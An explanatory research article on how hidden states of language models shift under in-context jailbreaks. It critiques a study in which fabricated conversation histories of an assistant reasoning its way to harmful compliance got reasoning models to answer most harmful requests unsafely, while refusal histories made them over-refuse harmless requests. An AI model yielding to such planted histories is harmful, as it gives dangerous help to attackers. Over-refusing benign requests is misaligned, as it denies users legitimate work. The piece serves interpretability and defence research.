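# Representation drift under in-context attacks: why benign and harmful inputs can shift in the same direction inside a language model

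## How a language model separates safe from unsafe requests, and how to describe a shift

Representation drift is the change in a language model's internal state for a given request when context is added. Developers train chat models to answer benign requests and refuse harmful ones, and the two kinds of request produce measurably different internal states. An in-context attack tries to change the model's behaviour only through text placed before the request, such as a fabricated history of bad answers. It leaves the model's weights, the numbers set during training, unchanged. Researchers who have examined models' internal states during such attacks report that the states for benign and harmful requests can drift in much the same direction. Whether this shared drift can explain a failed refusal depends on how far the states for each kind of request move and what that movement is measured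 against.

### From tokens to the last-token state

A language model reads text as tokens, each about the length of a short word or part of a longer one. It turns every token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (often 32 in models of seven or eight billion parameters). He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, write out the step that each layer repeats:

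$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + m_t^{l}$$

Here $h_t^{l}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $l$. $a_t^{l}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m_t^{l}$ comes from a small network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to pick the next token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

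Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the final token's hidden state can draw on the whole prompt. Most measurements in this field use this last-token state, and *Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that benign and harmful prompts differ most there. A chat template wraps each turn in markers that show who is speaking, so the final token in a chat model is usually one of these markers rather than part of the user's request.

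What a hidden state reveals depends on which token it is taken from. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares states at the last token of the request with states at the last token of the prompt in three chat models. States at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, and they yielded a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. At the end of the prompt, the grouping mainly followed whether the model refused. Removing the closing markers after the request lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%. The state at the last prompt token is therefore closely tied to how the model will reply, and a shift in it does not necessarily mean that the model no longer represents what the user asked for.

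### Where the two regions come from

Some of the separation exists before any safety training. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained simple classifiers on hidden states and concluded that models learn ethical concepts during pre-training, the first phase of training, in which they learn to predict text. Alignment, the later training towards helpful and harmless behaviour, then associates those concepts with the words of a refusal.

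*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the first half of that claim with a linear probe, a classifier that divides hidden states with a flat surface. The probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one (0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect). It was 0.907 to 0.944 for three base checkpoints that had never gone through alignment, and 0.946 to 0.976 for their aligned versions. A classifier given only which words occurred in each prompt reached 0.834 to 0.846. Much of what a probe detects may therefore be vocabulary, and a high score is weak evidence of safety training.

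Alignment changes how the states are arranged. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, clustered the last-token states of 1,176 harmful and 1,176 benign prompts without using the labels, then measured the share of harmful prompts that fell in clusters containing only harmful prompts. In the base version of Gemma-2-2B, the share was between 2% and 23%, depending on the layer. After instruction tuning, it reached 99% at the best layer, and in Llama-3.1-8B it reached 100%. Probes can still score highly on base models because they use the labels and can search thousands of dimensions for any direction that separates the classes, whereas clustering follows the largest differences. Instruction tuning most likely made an existing distinction one of the most prominent in the space.

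*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) offers a mechanism for this separation. In the layers studied, safety fine-tuning added a component to the weights, and its output lies mostly in directions the earlier weights could not reach. This separates the representations of prompts that engage the component from those of prompts that do not.

The link from these regions to behaviour also appears during training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) follows the released checkpoints of the open model OLMo. The base model rarely refused, and erasing its estimated refusal direction had a negligible effect. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers, the model had a working refusal direction. Erasing it had even larger effects in later checkpoints.

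How clearly a model separates benign from harmful prompts depends on the layer and on when the measurement is taken. Shen and colleagues found the two kinds of prompt mixed together in the shallow layers of Llama-3.1-8B and separated in the deeper ones. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares 300 benign and 300 harmful prompts in three reasoning models, which write out a reasoning trace before they answer. The two classes were only weakly separated just before the reasoning began and much more clearly separated just before the final answer. In such models, a measurement at the end of the prompt misses the clearer separation that develops later.

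### The refusal direction

The simplest summary of two clouds of points is the line between their centres. Write $h(x)$ for the last-token state of prompt $x$ at some chosen layer, and let $D_h$ and $D_b$ be sets of harmful and benign prompts. The class means are

$$\mu_h = \frac{1}{|D_h|}\sum_{x \in D_h} h(x), \qquad \mu_b = \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x \in D_b} h(x)$$

and the candidate refusal direction is their difference:

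$$r = \mu_h - \mu_b, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

The vector $r$ points from the benign centre to the harmful one, and its length is the distance between them. The unit vector $\hat{r}$ keeps only the direction.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed $r$ from 128 prompts of each class, once for every layer and every template token after the request. They then tested these candidates by intervening on the model, looking for one that suppressed refusal when erased from the hidden states, produced refusal when added to them, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour as little as possible. In each of 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they found a direction that could both suppress and produce refusal. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga when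 they added the direction.

That selection step matters because any two sets of prompts have a difference of means, and if the sets differ in length or topic as well as harmfulness, the resulting vector mixes all of these. Papers also compute the direction differently. Shen and colleagues take as their "safety direction" the first principal component, the direction along which the pooled states vary most. It coincides with the difference of means only if harmfulness is the main source of variation in the sample.

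A probe's accuracy as a classifier does not show whether the model uses the direction the probe finds. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports two refusal probes fitted to the same layer's states, one before a normalisation step and one after. They were equally accurate, but pushing states along one probe's direction had only half as much effect on the model's replies as pushing them along the other's. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) withdraws a claim about model internals because its probe correlated with the content of the prompts and had not been selected by intervention.

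### The safety boundary

If benign and harmful requests occupy different regions, an attack can be described as pushing a request across the boundary between them. The largest study to use this picture is *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, ACL 2025). It covers 32,507 prompts, including benign prompts, harmful prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts built to get around refusal) from seven attack methods. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the last-token state in the open model Vicuna-7B.

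They wanted a sample of that size because earlier papers, often based on a hundred prompts or fewer, disagreed about where in a model jailbreaks act. When they repeated the setup of He et al. with 100 prompts of each type, a straight line separated benign from harmful prompts, and most jailbreaks fell on the benign side. With 5,000 benign and 5,000 harmful prompts, a straight line no longer separated the two, and half the jailbreaks lay with the harmful prompts.

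Gao and colleagues concluded that harmful prompts form a compact cluster with a closed boundary, and that a jailbreak succeeds by moving a prompt out of the cluster, not necessarily towards the benign prompts. Because the boundary is "not directly measurable", they estimated how far away it lies by shifting the states of harmful prompts in a random direction. Without any shift, the model resisted over 99% of the prompts. This share fell as the distance grew, and at the first layer it dropped steeply between 10 and 20 units. They used the point of steepest fall as an estimate of the boundary.

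Their evidence for its shape is weaker than the sample size suggests. Benign and harmful prompts overlap in two-dimensional maps, but they can still be cleanly separable in the model's full space, which has thousands of dimensions. Lee and colleagues' probes, which work in the full space, separated the classes well in six other models. A large random push may also stop a model from refusing by garbling its computation.

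Gao and colleagues' defence is more informative because it intervenes on the model's internal states. It pulls outlying values back towards the average for known harmful prompts. Against one automated attack on Vicuna-7B, it raised the share of prompts the model resisted from 4% to 100%, and against another from 6% to 44%. Moving states back towards the harmful region can evidently restore refusal. But the result does not locate a surface between safe and unsafe requests, and the study did not test long contexts or multi-turn conversations.

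A language model uses its weights to turn internal states into the next token, and no component stores a safety boundary. An analyst fits the boundary to labelled states, and it remains the analyst's construct until an intervention shows that moving a state across it changes the reply as the boundary predicts.

### What an in-context attack adds

Language models can pick up patterns from their prompts without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model given a few English sentences with French translations will translate the next sentence without being told to. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) describes how an attacker can use this to undermine a model's training by filling the context with example exchanges, or shots, in which an assistant answers questions it should refuse. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta were all susceptible.

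The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, limits how many shots such an attack can include. Success rises sharply with the number of shots, according to *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026). Developers lengthened context windows so that models could work with whole documents and long conversations, which also gave attackers room for more shots.

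A model can also learn the opposite fault, over-refusal, from earlier turns in which an assistant turns down harmless requests. In *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure*, Zhou, Zare Zade and Zhu (2026) call both kinds of conversation history counter-aligned. They report that one such history made benign and harmful prompts "shift in a similar direction" inside reasoning models.

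### Notation for a shift

Let $h(C,x)$ be the last-token state when context $C$ comes before prompt $x$, at the same layer as the clean state $h(x)$. The drift of $x$ under $C$ is

$$h(C,x) - h(x)$$

Averaging the drift over benign prompts gives $\Delta_b$, and averaging it over harmful prompts gives $\Delta_h$. Each class mean moves by its own average drift, so under attack the means are $\mu_b + \Delta_b$ and $\mu_h + \Delta_h$. Subtracting one from the other gives the gap between the classes:

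$$(\mu_h + \Delta_h) - (\mu_b + \Delta_b) = \underbrace{(\mu_h - \mu_b)}_{\text{clean gap}} + \underbrace{(\Delta_h - \Delta_b)}_{\text{class-specific shift}}$$

Whatever the two drifts share, the common shift, cancels. It can be enormous and leave the gap exactly as it was.

We learn little from knowing only that both classes shift in the same direction, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose we measure position along $\hat{r}$. The clean benign mean is at 0, the clean harmful mean is at 10, and a dividing point fitted on prompts without added context is at 5. Suppose the added context then pushes both classes down, towards the benign side.

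| Benign shift | Harmful shift | Means under attack (benign, harmful) | Gap | Harmful mean relative to the dividing point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | −3, 7 | 10 | still on the harmful side |
| −6 | −6 | −6, 4 | 10 | now on the benign side |
| −1 | −4 | −1, 6 | 7 | still on the harmful side |
| −2 | −8 | −2, 2 | 4 | now on the benign side |
| −8 | −2 | −8, 8 | 16 | still on the harmful side |

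In every row the two shifts point in exactly the same direction, yet the gap is preserved, narrowed or widened depending on their sizes.

In a parallel shift, $\Delta_h$ and $\Delta_b$ are about equal, as in the first two rows, so the distance between the class means stays about the same. In convergence, that distance shrinks, as in the third and fourth rows. In more than one dimension, the class-specific shift $\delta = \Delta_h - \Delta_b$ must point at least partly against the clean gap $r$ for the means to move closer. They do so exactly when $2\,r \cdot \delta + \lVert \delta \rVert^2 < 0$.

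Crossing the clean boundary is a separate matter, since it depends on where a state ends up relative to a surface that has stayed put. For a linear boundary, let the score $s(h) = w \cdot h + b$ be positive on the harmful side, with $w$ and $b$ fitted on clean prompts. The drift changes a prompt's score by

$$w \cdot \big(h(C,x) - h(x)\big)$$

and a harmful prompt crosses when this change is negative and larger in size than its clean score. What happens to benign prompts does not enter into it. *Steering Externalities* (2026) contains the same calculation for a vector that an operator adds deliberately: a single push applied to every prompt lowers every score by the same amount, and can carry harmful prompts over the line with the gap intact.

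Lee and colleagues observed something close to the second row of the table in real models, although their shift came from fine-tuning on harmful examples rather than from added context. They trained a probe on the clean model and applied it unchanged to the altered one. AUROC stayed between 0.750 and 0.995 across 72 runs, so harmful prompts still tended to score above benign ones. But in 49 of the runs, the probe's original threshold classified at most 60% of prompts correctly, because the scores as a whole had moved past it.

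Class means don't capture the spread of each class. Two classes whose means move closer together remain easy to tell apart if each class also becomes more compact. Classes can also become harder to separate when their means shift perfectly in parallel, if they spread out until they overlap. The last-token state at a given layer also has limited power to explain an in-context attack, because later layers can still attend directly to the added context. Two prompts with the same last-token state at a middle layer may therefore get different replies if the preceding text differs.

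## The experiment in which benign and harmful prompts moved together

Zhou and colleagues based their claim about a shared shift on four open-weight reasoning models. They measured how often a counter-aligned history changed the models' answers, then compared hidden states with and without that history. The history had a large effect on behaviour. The evidence about hidden states consists of linear probes, two-dimensional plots and a cosine similarity test, but the plots and the similarity test can fail to distinguish a parallel shift from convergence.

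### The attack and its two reduced versions

The attacker in this study controls only the conversation and has no access to the model's weights, gradients or hidden states. Unlike an ordinary user, the attacker can also write the assistant's earlier turns, including their reasoning traces. Standard commercial interfaces usually accept a user's text only as user turns and may filter out reasoning, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may not work on such systems. But anyone running an open-weight model can format the conversation as they like.

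The researchers preceded harmful requests with conversation turns in which the assistant reasons its way to complying with other harmful requests, and benign requests with turns in which it reasons its way to refusing other benign ones. The test set had 400 harmful requests from AdvBench and 500 benign requests from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models often mistake for harmful ones. The requests in the earlier turns came from the same two collections but did not overlap with the test requests.

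The models were OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and three from the DeepSeek-R1 series: DSQwen3-8B, DSQwen2-14B and DSLLaMA3-8B. A separate safety model judged each reply's reasoning trace and final answer. The researchers checked its ratings by having other safety models judge DSQwen2-14B's replies. At 16 shots, the main judge rated 93.5% of the final answers unsafe and Llama Guard 4 rated 91.0% unsafe, so the result doesn't depend on how lenient or strict one judge is.

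Two baselines each remove one part of the full attack. The single-message baseline keeps the bad answers and their reasoning but puts them inside the user's request as ordinary examples, instead of presenting them as the model's earlier turns. The answers-only baseline keeps the conversation format and the bad answers but drops the reasoning.

### What happened to the answers

The table gives the percentage of final answers to harmful requests that the judge rated unsafe.

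| Condition | No shots | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack, average of four models | 23.00 | 39.25 | 69.31 | 81.13 |
| Single-message baseline, average | 23.00 | 17.69 | 24.38 | 29.06 |
| Answers-only baseline, average | 23.00 | 4.62 | 13.62 | 17.51 |
| Full attack, GPT-oss-20B | 0.00 | 2.25 | 42.00 | 78.75 |
| Full attack, DSQwen3-8B | 1.00 | 55.75 | 85.25 | 89.00 |
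| Full attack, DSQwen2-14B | 50.25 | 65.25 | 89.25 | 93.50 |
| Full attack, DSLLaMA3-8B | 40.75 | 33.75 | 60.75 | 63.25 |

GPT-oss-20B and DSQwen3-8B, the two models that almost never gave unsafe answers without the attack, gave them most of the time at 16 shots. DSLLaMA3-8B fits the pattern less well. It was slightly safer with four shots of the full attack than with no attack, and at 16 shots the single-message baseline was slightly more effective than the full attack (64.50% against 63.25%).

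The answers-only baseline made the models safer on average than they were with no added context, even though it showed them a series of harmful answers. On DSLLaMA3-8B at 16 shots, it raised the share of unsafe reasoning traces from 85.25% to 95.00% but lowered the share of unsafe final answers from 40.75% to 27.05%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to self-correction, in which the model starts to reason towards a harmful answer but recovers before it replies. They didn't test that explanation directly, but the figures show that unsafe reasoning doesn't always lead to an unsafe answer.

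With no attack, the gap between unsafe reasoning and unsafe answers was widest in GPT-oss-20B, where the judge rated 54.75% of reasoning traces unsafe but none of the final answers. At 16 shots of the full attack, unsafe reasoning rose by 31 percentage points to 85.75%, and unsafe answers rose to 78.75%. Much of the attack's effect was therefore on whether unsafe reasoning led to an unsafe answer. This matters for the hidden-state measurements because Zhou and colleagues took them at the end of the prompt, before the model had started reasoning.

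Removing the reasoning traces makes the history shorter as well as less persuasive, and the study has no condition with an equally long history of ordinary, harmless conversation. The complete attack works far better than either reduced version, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the content of the reasoning and how much from the length of the history.

### Over-refusal followed a different pattern

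The benign requests came with a history of refusals, so their results belong to a separate experiment. The average refusal rate rose from 17.45% with no shots to 41.10% with 4, then stayed about level, at 38.80% with 8 shots and 40.70% with 16. These rates include replies that open with a refusal but then help.

Only DSQwen3-8B refused more with every increase in shots. Its refusal rate on benign requests was already 49.60% without any attack and rose to 76.60% at 16 shots. GPT-oss-20B peaked at 45.60% with 4 shots and fell to 36.00% with 16. The baselines also came much closer to the full attack here. At 4 shots, they produced average refusal rates of about 32%, and on DSLLaMA3-8B and DSQwen2-14B the answers-only baseline produced more refusals than the full attack.

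A few examples of refusal were apparently enough to make these models more cautious, whether or not the examples included the reasoning behind the refusals. Steady growth with the number of shots appeared only for the harmful requests. The hidden-state analysis is also limited to harmful requests, and it uses only the history of harmful compliance.

### What the projection shows

Zhou and colleagues sampled 300 benign and 300 harmful prompts and placed the same harmful history before all of them. Because the history was the same, any difference in how the two classes moved had to come from the prompts. They recorded the last-token state at the final layer for each prompt, with and without the history, and reduced these states to two dimensions.

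The reduction used principal component analysis (PCA). The first axis, called the first principal component, captures the most variation in the data, and each further axis captures the most remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. Keeping the first two axes gives a two-dimensional map. Zhou and colleagues chose PCA over t-SNE, another common way of drawing such maps, because t-SNE preserves which points are neighbours but not the overall layout. This was a sensible choice for studying the direction of movement.

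Without added context, benign and harmful prompts formed separate clusters. Under the full attack, both clusters moved towards a shared region, and they ended up closer together at 16 shots than at 4. Zhou and colleagues marked each class's movement with an arrow, and the two arrows in each plot point in largely the same direction.

In the plots for DSQwen3-8B and GPT-oss-20B, the baselines also moved benign and harmful prompts along roughly parallel paths, so the two classes stayed apart. Both baselines failed on these models. Neither got an unsafe final answer from GPT-oss-20B at any number of shots, and the highest rate of unsafe final answers on DSQwen3-8B was 2.5%. Benign and harmful prompts therefore moved in about the same direction both when the models kept refusing and when they stopped refusing.

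If the plots are accurate, the benign and harmful prompts also converge under the successful attack but not under the unsuccessful ones, so moving in the same direction is not enough to make an attack succeed. This comparison rests on a few plots judged by eye, and convergence could accompany a successful attack without causing its success.

Zhou and colleagues also infer that the attack makes the model more likely to represent harmful prompts as benign. The plots don't establish this. The two classes can converge without the harmful prompts crossing the clean boundary, and they may meet in a region that benign prompts didn't occupy before. The models' replies don't establish it either, because the study doesn't report how the models answered benign prompts placed after the harmful history.

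### How the fitting of the projection shapes the picture

Zhou and colleagues fitted PCA to clean and attacked prompts together. With the notation from the previous section, it is possible to work out what this does to the picture. Take four groups of equal size: clean benign, clean harmful, attacked benign and attacked harmful. Let $\bar\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_b + \Delta_h)$ be the average drift of the two classes, and let $\bar r = r + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta$ be the average of the gap before and after the attack. The variation between the four group means is then

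$$\Sigma_{\text{between}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\bar r\,\bar r^{\top} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\bar\Delta\,\bar\Delta^{\top} + \tfrac{1}{16}\,\delta\,\delta^{\top}$$

PCA finds the directions that maximize the sum of this quantity and the ordinary spread within each group. The average drift contributes to that sum in proportion to its squared length. The class-specific shift $\delta$, which determines whether the classes converge, has only a quarter of that weight.

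Suppose the clean gap is 10 units, the attack narrows it to 4, and both classes drift by an average of 20 units at right angles to the gap. The drift contributes a variance of $20^2/4 = 100$, while the variance along the line between the classes is $7^2/4 + 6^2/16 = 14.5$. The drift accounts for about 87% of the variation between groups, so PCA will tend to use it as the first axis. Arrows drawn on such a map will look aligned almost regardless of the smaller differences between the classes. If the prompts vary more in some unrelated way, such as topic, than along the line between the classes, that line won't become the second axis, and the map can lose much of the separation.

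This kind of loss has happened with real prompts. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, plotted benign and harmful prompts by much the same procedure, using last-token states from the final layer and one PCA for both classes. In Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, a model that reliably refused harmful requests, the two classes looked mixed on the first two components, but a flat plane separated them when the researchers added the third. The comparison involved no attack, and the classes appeared to overlap only because the two-dimensional plot left out the third component.

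In principle, PCA can remove all the information that distinguishes two classes. *On unsupervised projections and second order signals* (2022) constructs pairs of classes whose distributions become identical after PCA, so no classifier can do better than guess from the projected points. This can happen because PCA doesn't use class labels and may discard the direction that separates the classes. An overlap in a PCA plot is therefore weak evidence that two classes have merged. A visible gap is stronger evidence that they are separate, because a linear projection can't create a gap that doesn't exist in the full space.

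Given that asymmetry, the separation that remains under the baselines is probably real. The convergence under the full attack might also be real, or the classes might still be separated along a third direction that the plot omits.

The plots are also hard to compare with one another. Zhou and colleagues report running PCA separately for each combination of model and attack method, so the axes of a full-attack plot and a baseline plot may not represent the same directions. They drew the arrows by hand as an illustration and give no angle or length for the drift. Two numbers computed in the full representation space would have been more informative: the cosine of the angle between $\Delta_b$ and $\Delta_h$, which measures whether the classes move in the same direction, and the ratio $\lVert r + \delta \rVert / \lVert r \rVert$, which falls below 1 when the class means converge.

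Other researchers choose the axes differently. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* fits PCA only on clean benign and harmful prompts, then projects the attacked prompts onto those fixed axes. This keeps a large common shift from dominating the plot, but the plot doesn't show movement at right angles to the chosen axes. *NeuroBreak* (2025), which describes a tool for inspecting jailbreaks, includes a view with the harmfulness direction as one axis and the largest remaining source of variation as the other. This view shows how far a prompt lies from the estimated boundary, provided the harmfulness direction is sound.

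Even a well-chosen projection depends on which prompts go into it. *TERM* (2026), a study of a jailbreak defence, includes t-SNE plots of several families of jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the layout changed when the researchers used a different set of benign prompts. They treat their plots as qualitative and not as evidence of separability in the original space. The plots by Zhou and colleagues should be read the same way.

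### The layer-by-layer similarity test

Zhou and colleagues recognised that a two-dimensional plot might mislead and added a test that uses every dimension. It rests on cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors $u$ and $v$ and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

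The design follows *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which examined where in a model the difference between benign and harmful requests arises. All the prompts ended with the same template token, so their last-token vectors were identical at the start, and any difference at a later layer had to come from earlier in the prompt. Li and colleagues compared these vectors in 500 random pairs of each kind, drawn from 100 benign and 100 harmful requests. In four aligned chat models, benign–harmful pairs became less similar than benign–benign pairs from somewhere in the middle layers onwards. The three pre-trained versions they could test showed no such gap.

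Using the same numbers of prompts and pairs, Zhou and colleagues measured similarity for benign–benign pairs without an attack, benign–harmful pairs without an attack, and the same benign–harmful pairs with a 16-shot history placed before the harmful prompt. The history raised the benign–harmful similarity in most layers of all four models. This is evidence that the drift isn't limited to the plots or to the final layer.

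The test measures something different from the plots, however. In the attacked pairs, only the harmful prompt followed the history. A higher similarity therefore means that the representations of attacked harmful prompts point in a direction closer to that of clean benign prompts. It can't show that the two classes drift the same way, because the benign prompts never drifted. It also can't show that the classes become harder to tell apart when both follow the same history, which would require pairs in which both prompts were attacked.

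Even with such pairs, cosine similarity could rise without any convergence. In a two-dimensional example, the clean boundary is the horizontal axis, with harmful prompts above it and benign prompts below. A benign prompt is at (10, −5) and a harmful one is at (10, 5).

| Who receives a shift of (20, 0) | Benign state | Harmful state | Cosine similarity | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
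| Neither | (10, −5) | (10, 5) | 0.60 | 10.0 |
| Harmful prompt only, as in the study | (10, −5) | (30, 5) | 0.81 | 22.4 |
| Both prompts | (30, −5) | (30, 5) | 0.95 | 10.0 |

The harmful prompt stays 5 units above the boundary throughout. In the second row, its similarity to the benign prompt rises even though the distance between them more than doubles. The perfectly parallel shift in the third row produces the largest rise. Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so it rises when a long shared shift makes the angle between two vectors smaller.

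Real hidden states often sit well away from the origin, and an offset they share can make them look more similar than they otherwise would. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that the average similarity between cluster centres in a layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model, fell from 0.362 to 0.002 when the researchers subtracted the overall mean from the states. Nearly all the apparent similarity came from the shared offset.

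The size of that offset differs between models. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), the average similarity between the last hidden states of different prompts was about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 in a Pythia model, so similarity scores can't be compared directly across models. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing conditions within each model, but a history that lengthens the common offset would still raise their measure.

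A few coordinates can also dominate cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that in four earlier models, including BERT and GPT-2, between one and five of the 768 coordinates largely determined the cosine similarity in later layers. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, one coordinate supplied more than 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. When the researchers set coordinates to zero one at a time, they found that the coordinates that dominated similarity were not the ones that most influenced the models' predictions.

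Those dominant coordinates correlated strongly with a token's position in the text. If current reasoning models have similar coordinates, a 16-shot history could change the similarity just by moving the final token much further along. As a remedy, Timkey and van Schijndel standardised every coordinate, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Zhou and colleagues describe no such step, and it is unknown how much it would change their curves.

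Cosine similarity also ignores how far a state has moved. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) tests whether the movement of hidden states between tokens and layers predicts a correct answer. In the Qwen3 family of reasoning models, a score based on distance did much better than versions based on cosine similarity, one of which often did worse than chance. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, the cosine versions could match or beat the distance-based score. Detecting an attack is a different task, but the Qwen3 result shows that measuring only direction can miss useful information about distance.

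Li and colleagues acknowledged that cosine similarity loses some of the information in the hidden states. They used it to find a rough range of layers, then tested that range by scaling the layers' weights and observing how refusals changed. Zhou and colleagues used the same measurement without that intervention. They also fitted linear probes on clean prompts and applied them to benign and harmful prompts under attack, which comes closer to testing whether harmful prompts cross the boundary learned from clean prompts.

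## Testing the boundary with linear classifiers

Zhou and colleagues fitted linear probes on clean prompts. The probes recognised nearly every harmful prompt without the attack and almost none with it. This is good evidence that the harmful prompts moved relative to the boundary, but weak evidence about how the benign prompts moved or whether the two classes became harder to tell apart.

### How a frozen probe works

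A linear probe gives each hidden state a score, $s(h) = w \cdot h + b$, which is positive on the harmful side of the boundary. Logistic regression, a common way to fit such a probe, turns the score into a probability that the prompt is harmful:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(h)}}$$

Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ so that these probabilities match the training prompts' labels as closely as possible. At the boundary, the score is 0 and the probability is one half.

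A hidden state often has more coordinates than there are training prompts, so a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of those prompts, even a random one. Researchers therefore test the probe on held-out prompts that were not used to fit it. They also usually add a penalty for large weights, called L2 regularisation, which discourages the probe from relying on chance patterns in the training prompts.

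A frozen probe keeps its $w$ and $b$ when researchers apply it to attacked prompts, so any change in its output must come from movement in the hidden states. This tests whether the prompts have crossed the old boundary. To test whether any flat boundary still separates the classes, researchers retrain the probe by fitting new weights to the attacked prompts.

### The result on DSQwen2-14B

Zhou and colleagues ran the test on one of their four models, DSQwen2-14B. They fitted one L2-regularised logistic regression per layer to the last-token states from 500 benign and 500 harmful prompts. They then tested each frozen probe on another 100 prompts of each class, first with no history and then with 4 or 16 shots of harmful compliance before every prompt, benign or harmful.

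Without a history, the probes were almost perfectly accurate on both classes at nearly every layer. With a history, accuracy on benign prompts stayed close to 1.0, while accuracy on harmful prompts fell to near zero in most layers. This drop was more complete with 16 shots than with 4.

The pattern was the same when the researchers first reduced the hidden states to 64 dimensions, using a PCA fitted only on clean training prompts. A probe with 64 weights and 1,000 training prompts has much less room to overfit, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation for the collapse. But the researchers trained both probes only on clean prompts, and the test with 64 dimensions doesn't show how either probe would behave on long conversations in general.

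The probes' accuracy on harmful prompts also changed much more than the model's behaviour. Unsafe final answers rose only from about 50% without an attack to 65% with 4 shots, while the probes went from classifying nearly all harmful prompts correctly to misclassifying nearly all of them in most layers. The two experiments may not have used the same prompts, but the mismatch is too large for the probes' classifications to closely predict the model's replies. A reasoning model generates further text between the end of the prompt and the final answer, and that reasoning can affect the answer.

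Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attack "selectively moves harmful prompt representations" into the benign region rather than shifting both classes equally. This could be true even though their main finding is that benign and harmful prompts shift in a similar direction. Suppose the boundary is a horizontal line with harmful prompts 5 units above it and benign prompts 5 units below. The history moves benign prompts 20 units to the right, and harmful prompts 20 units to the right and 8 down. The directions differ by only 22 degrees, but the benign prompts stay 5 units below the boundary while the harmful prompts cross it and end up 3 units below. The probe would then detect a selective shift, even though most of the movement is common to both classes. Whether this happened in DSQwen2-14B depends on how far the benign prompts moved toward or away from the boundary, which accuracy doesn't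 measure.

### Three different shifts with the same accuracy

The probe classifies a benign prompt correctly if the prompt's representation falls anywhere on the benign side of the boundary. The representation can therefore move much deeper into that side without changing the probe's accuracy.

Suppose that probe scores without an attack average −2 for benign prompts and +2 for harmful ones. Both classes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the boundary is at 0. Now consider three possible effects of an attack:

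- a common shift, which lowers every score by 3;
- a harmful-only shift, which lowers the harmful scores by 3 and leaves the benign scores alone;
- a convergent shift, which moves the benign mean to −3 and the harmful mean to −2.5.

| Effect of the attack | Benign mean | Harmful mean | Frozen probe, benign correct | Frozen probe, harmful correct | Retrained threshold, all correct | AUROC of the frozen scores |
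|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | −2 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Common shift | −5 | −1 | 100% | 2% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Harmful-only shift | −2 | −1 | 100% | 2% | 84% | 0.92 |
| Convergent shift | −3 | −2.5 | 100% | 0% | 69% | 0.76 |

The frozen probe gives almost the same result for all three shifts. A new threshold halfway between the shifted means separates them clearly, because its accuracy depends only on the gap $g$ between the means and the standard deviation $\sigma$:

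$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{2\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The gap of 4 after the common shift gives an accuracy of about 100%, the gap of 1 after the harmful-only shift gives about 84%, and the gap of 0.5 after the convergent shift gives about 69%.

On attacked prompts, Zhou and colleagues observed probe accuracies of 1.0 for benign prompts and 0 for harmful ones. Any probe with a high enough threshold would produce these accuracies by labelling every prompt benign, whether its scores ranked the two classes perfectly or at random. The published figures are therefore least informative about separability at the layers where harmful accuracy fell to zero. A layer where half the harmful prompts and no benign prompts scored above the boundary would be more informative, because at least that half must rank above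 the benign class.

Three more results would narrow down what happened. Each class's mean score with and without the history would show whether benign prompts moved along the probe's axis. The AUROC of the frozen probe's scores would show whether harmful prompts still tended to score above benign ones. The accuracy of probes retrained on attacked prompts would show whether the classes remained separable in some other direction, which the frozen probe can't detect.

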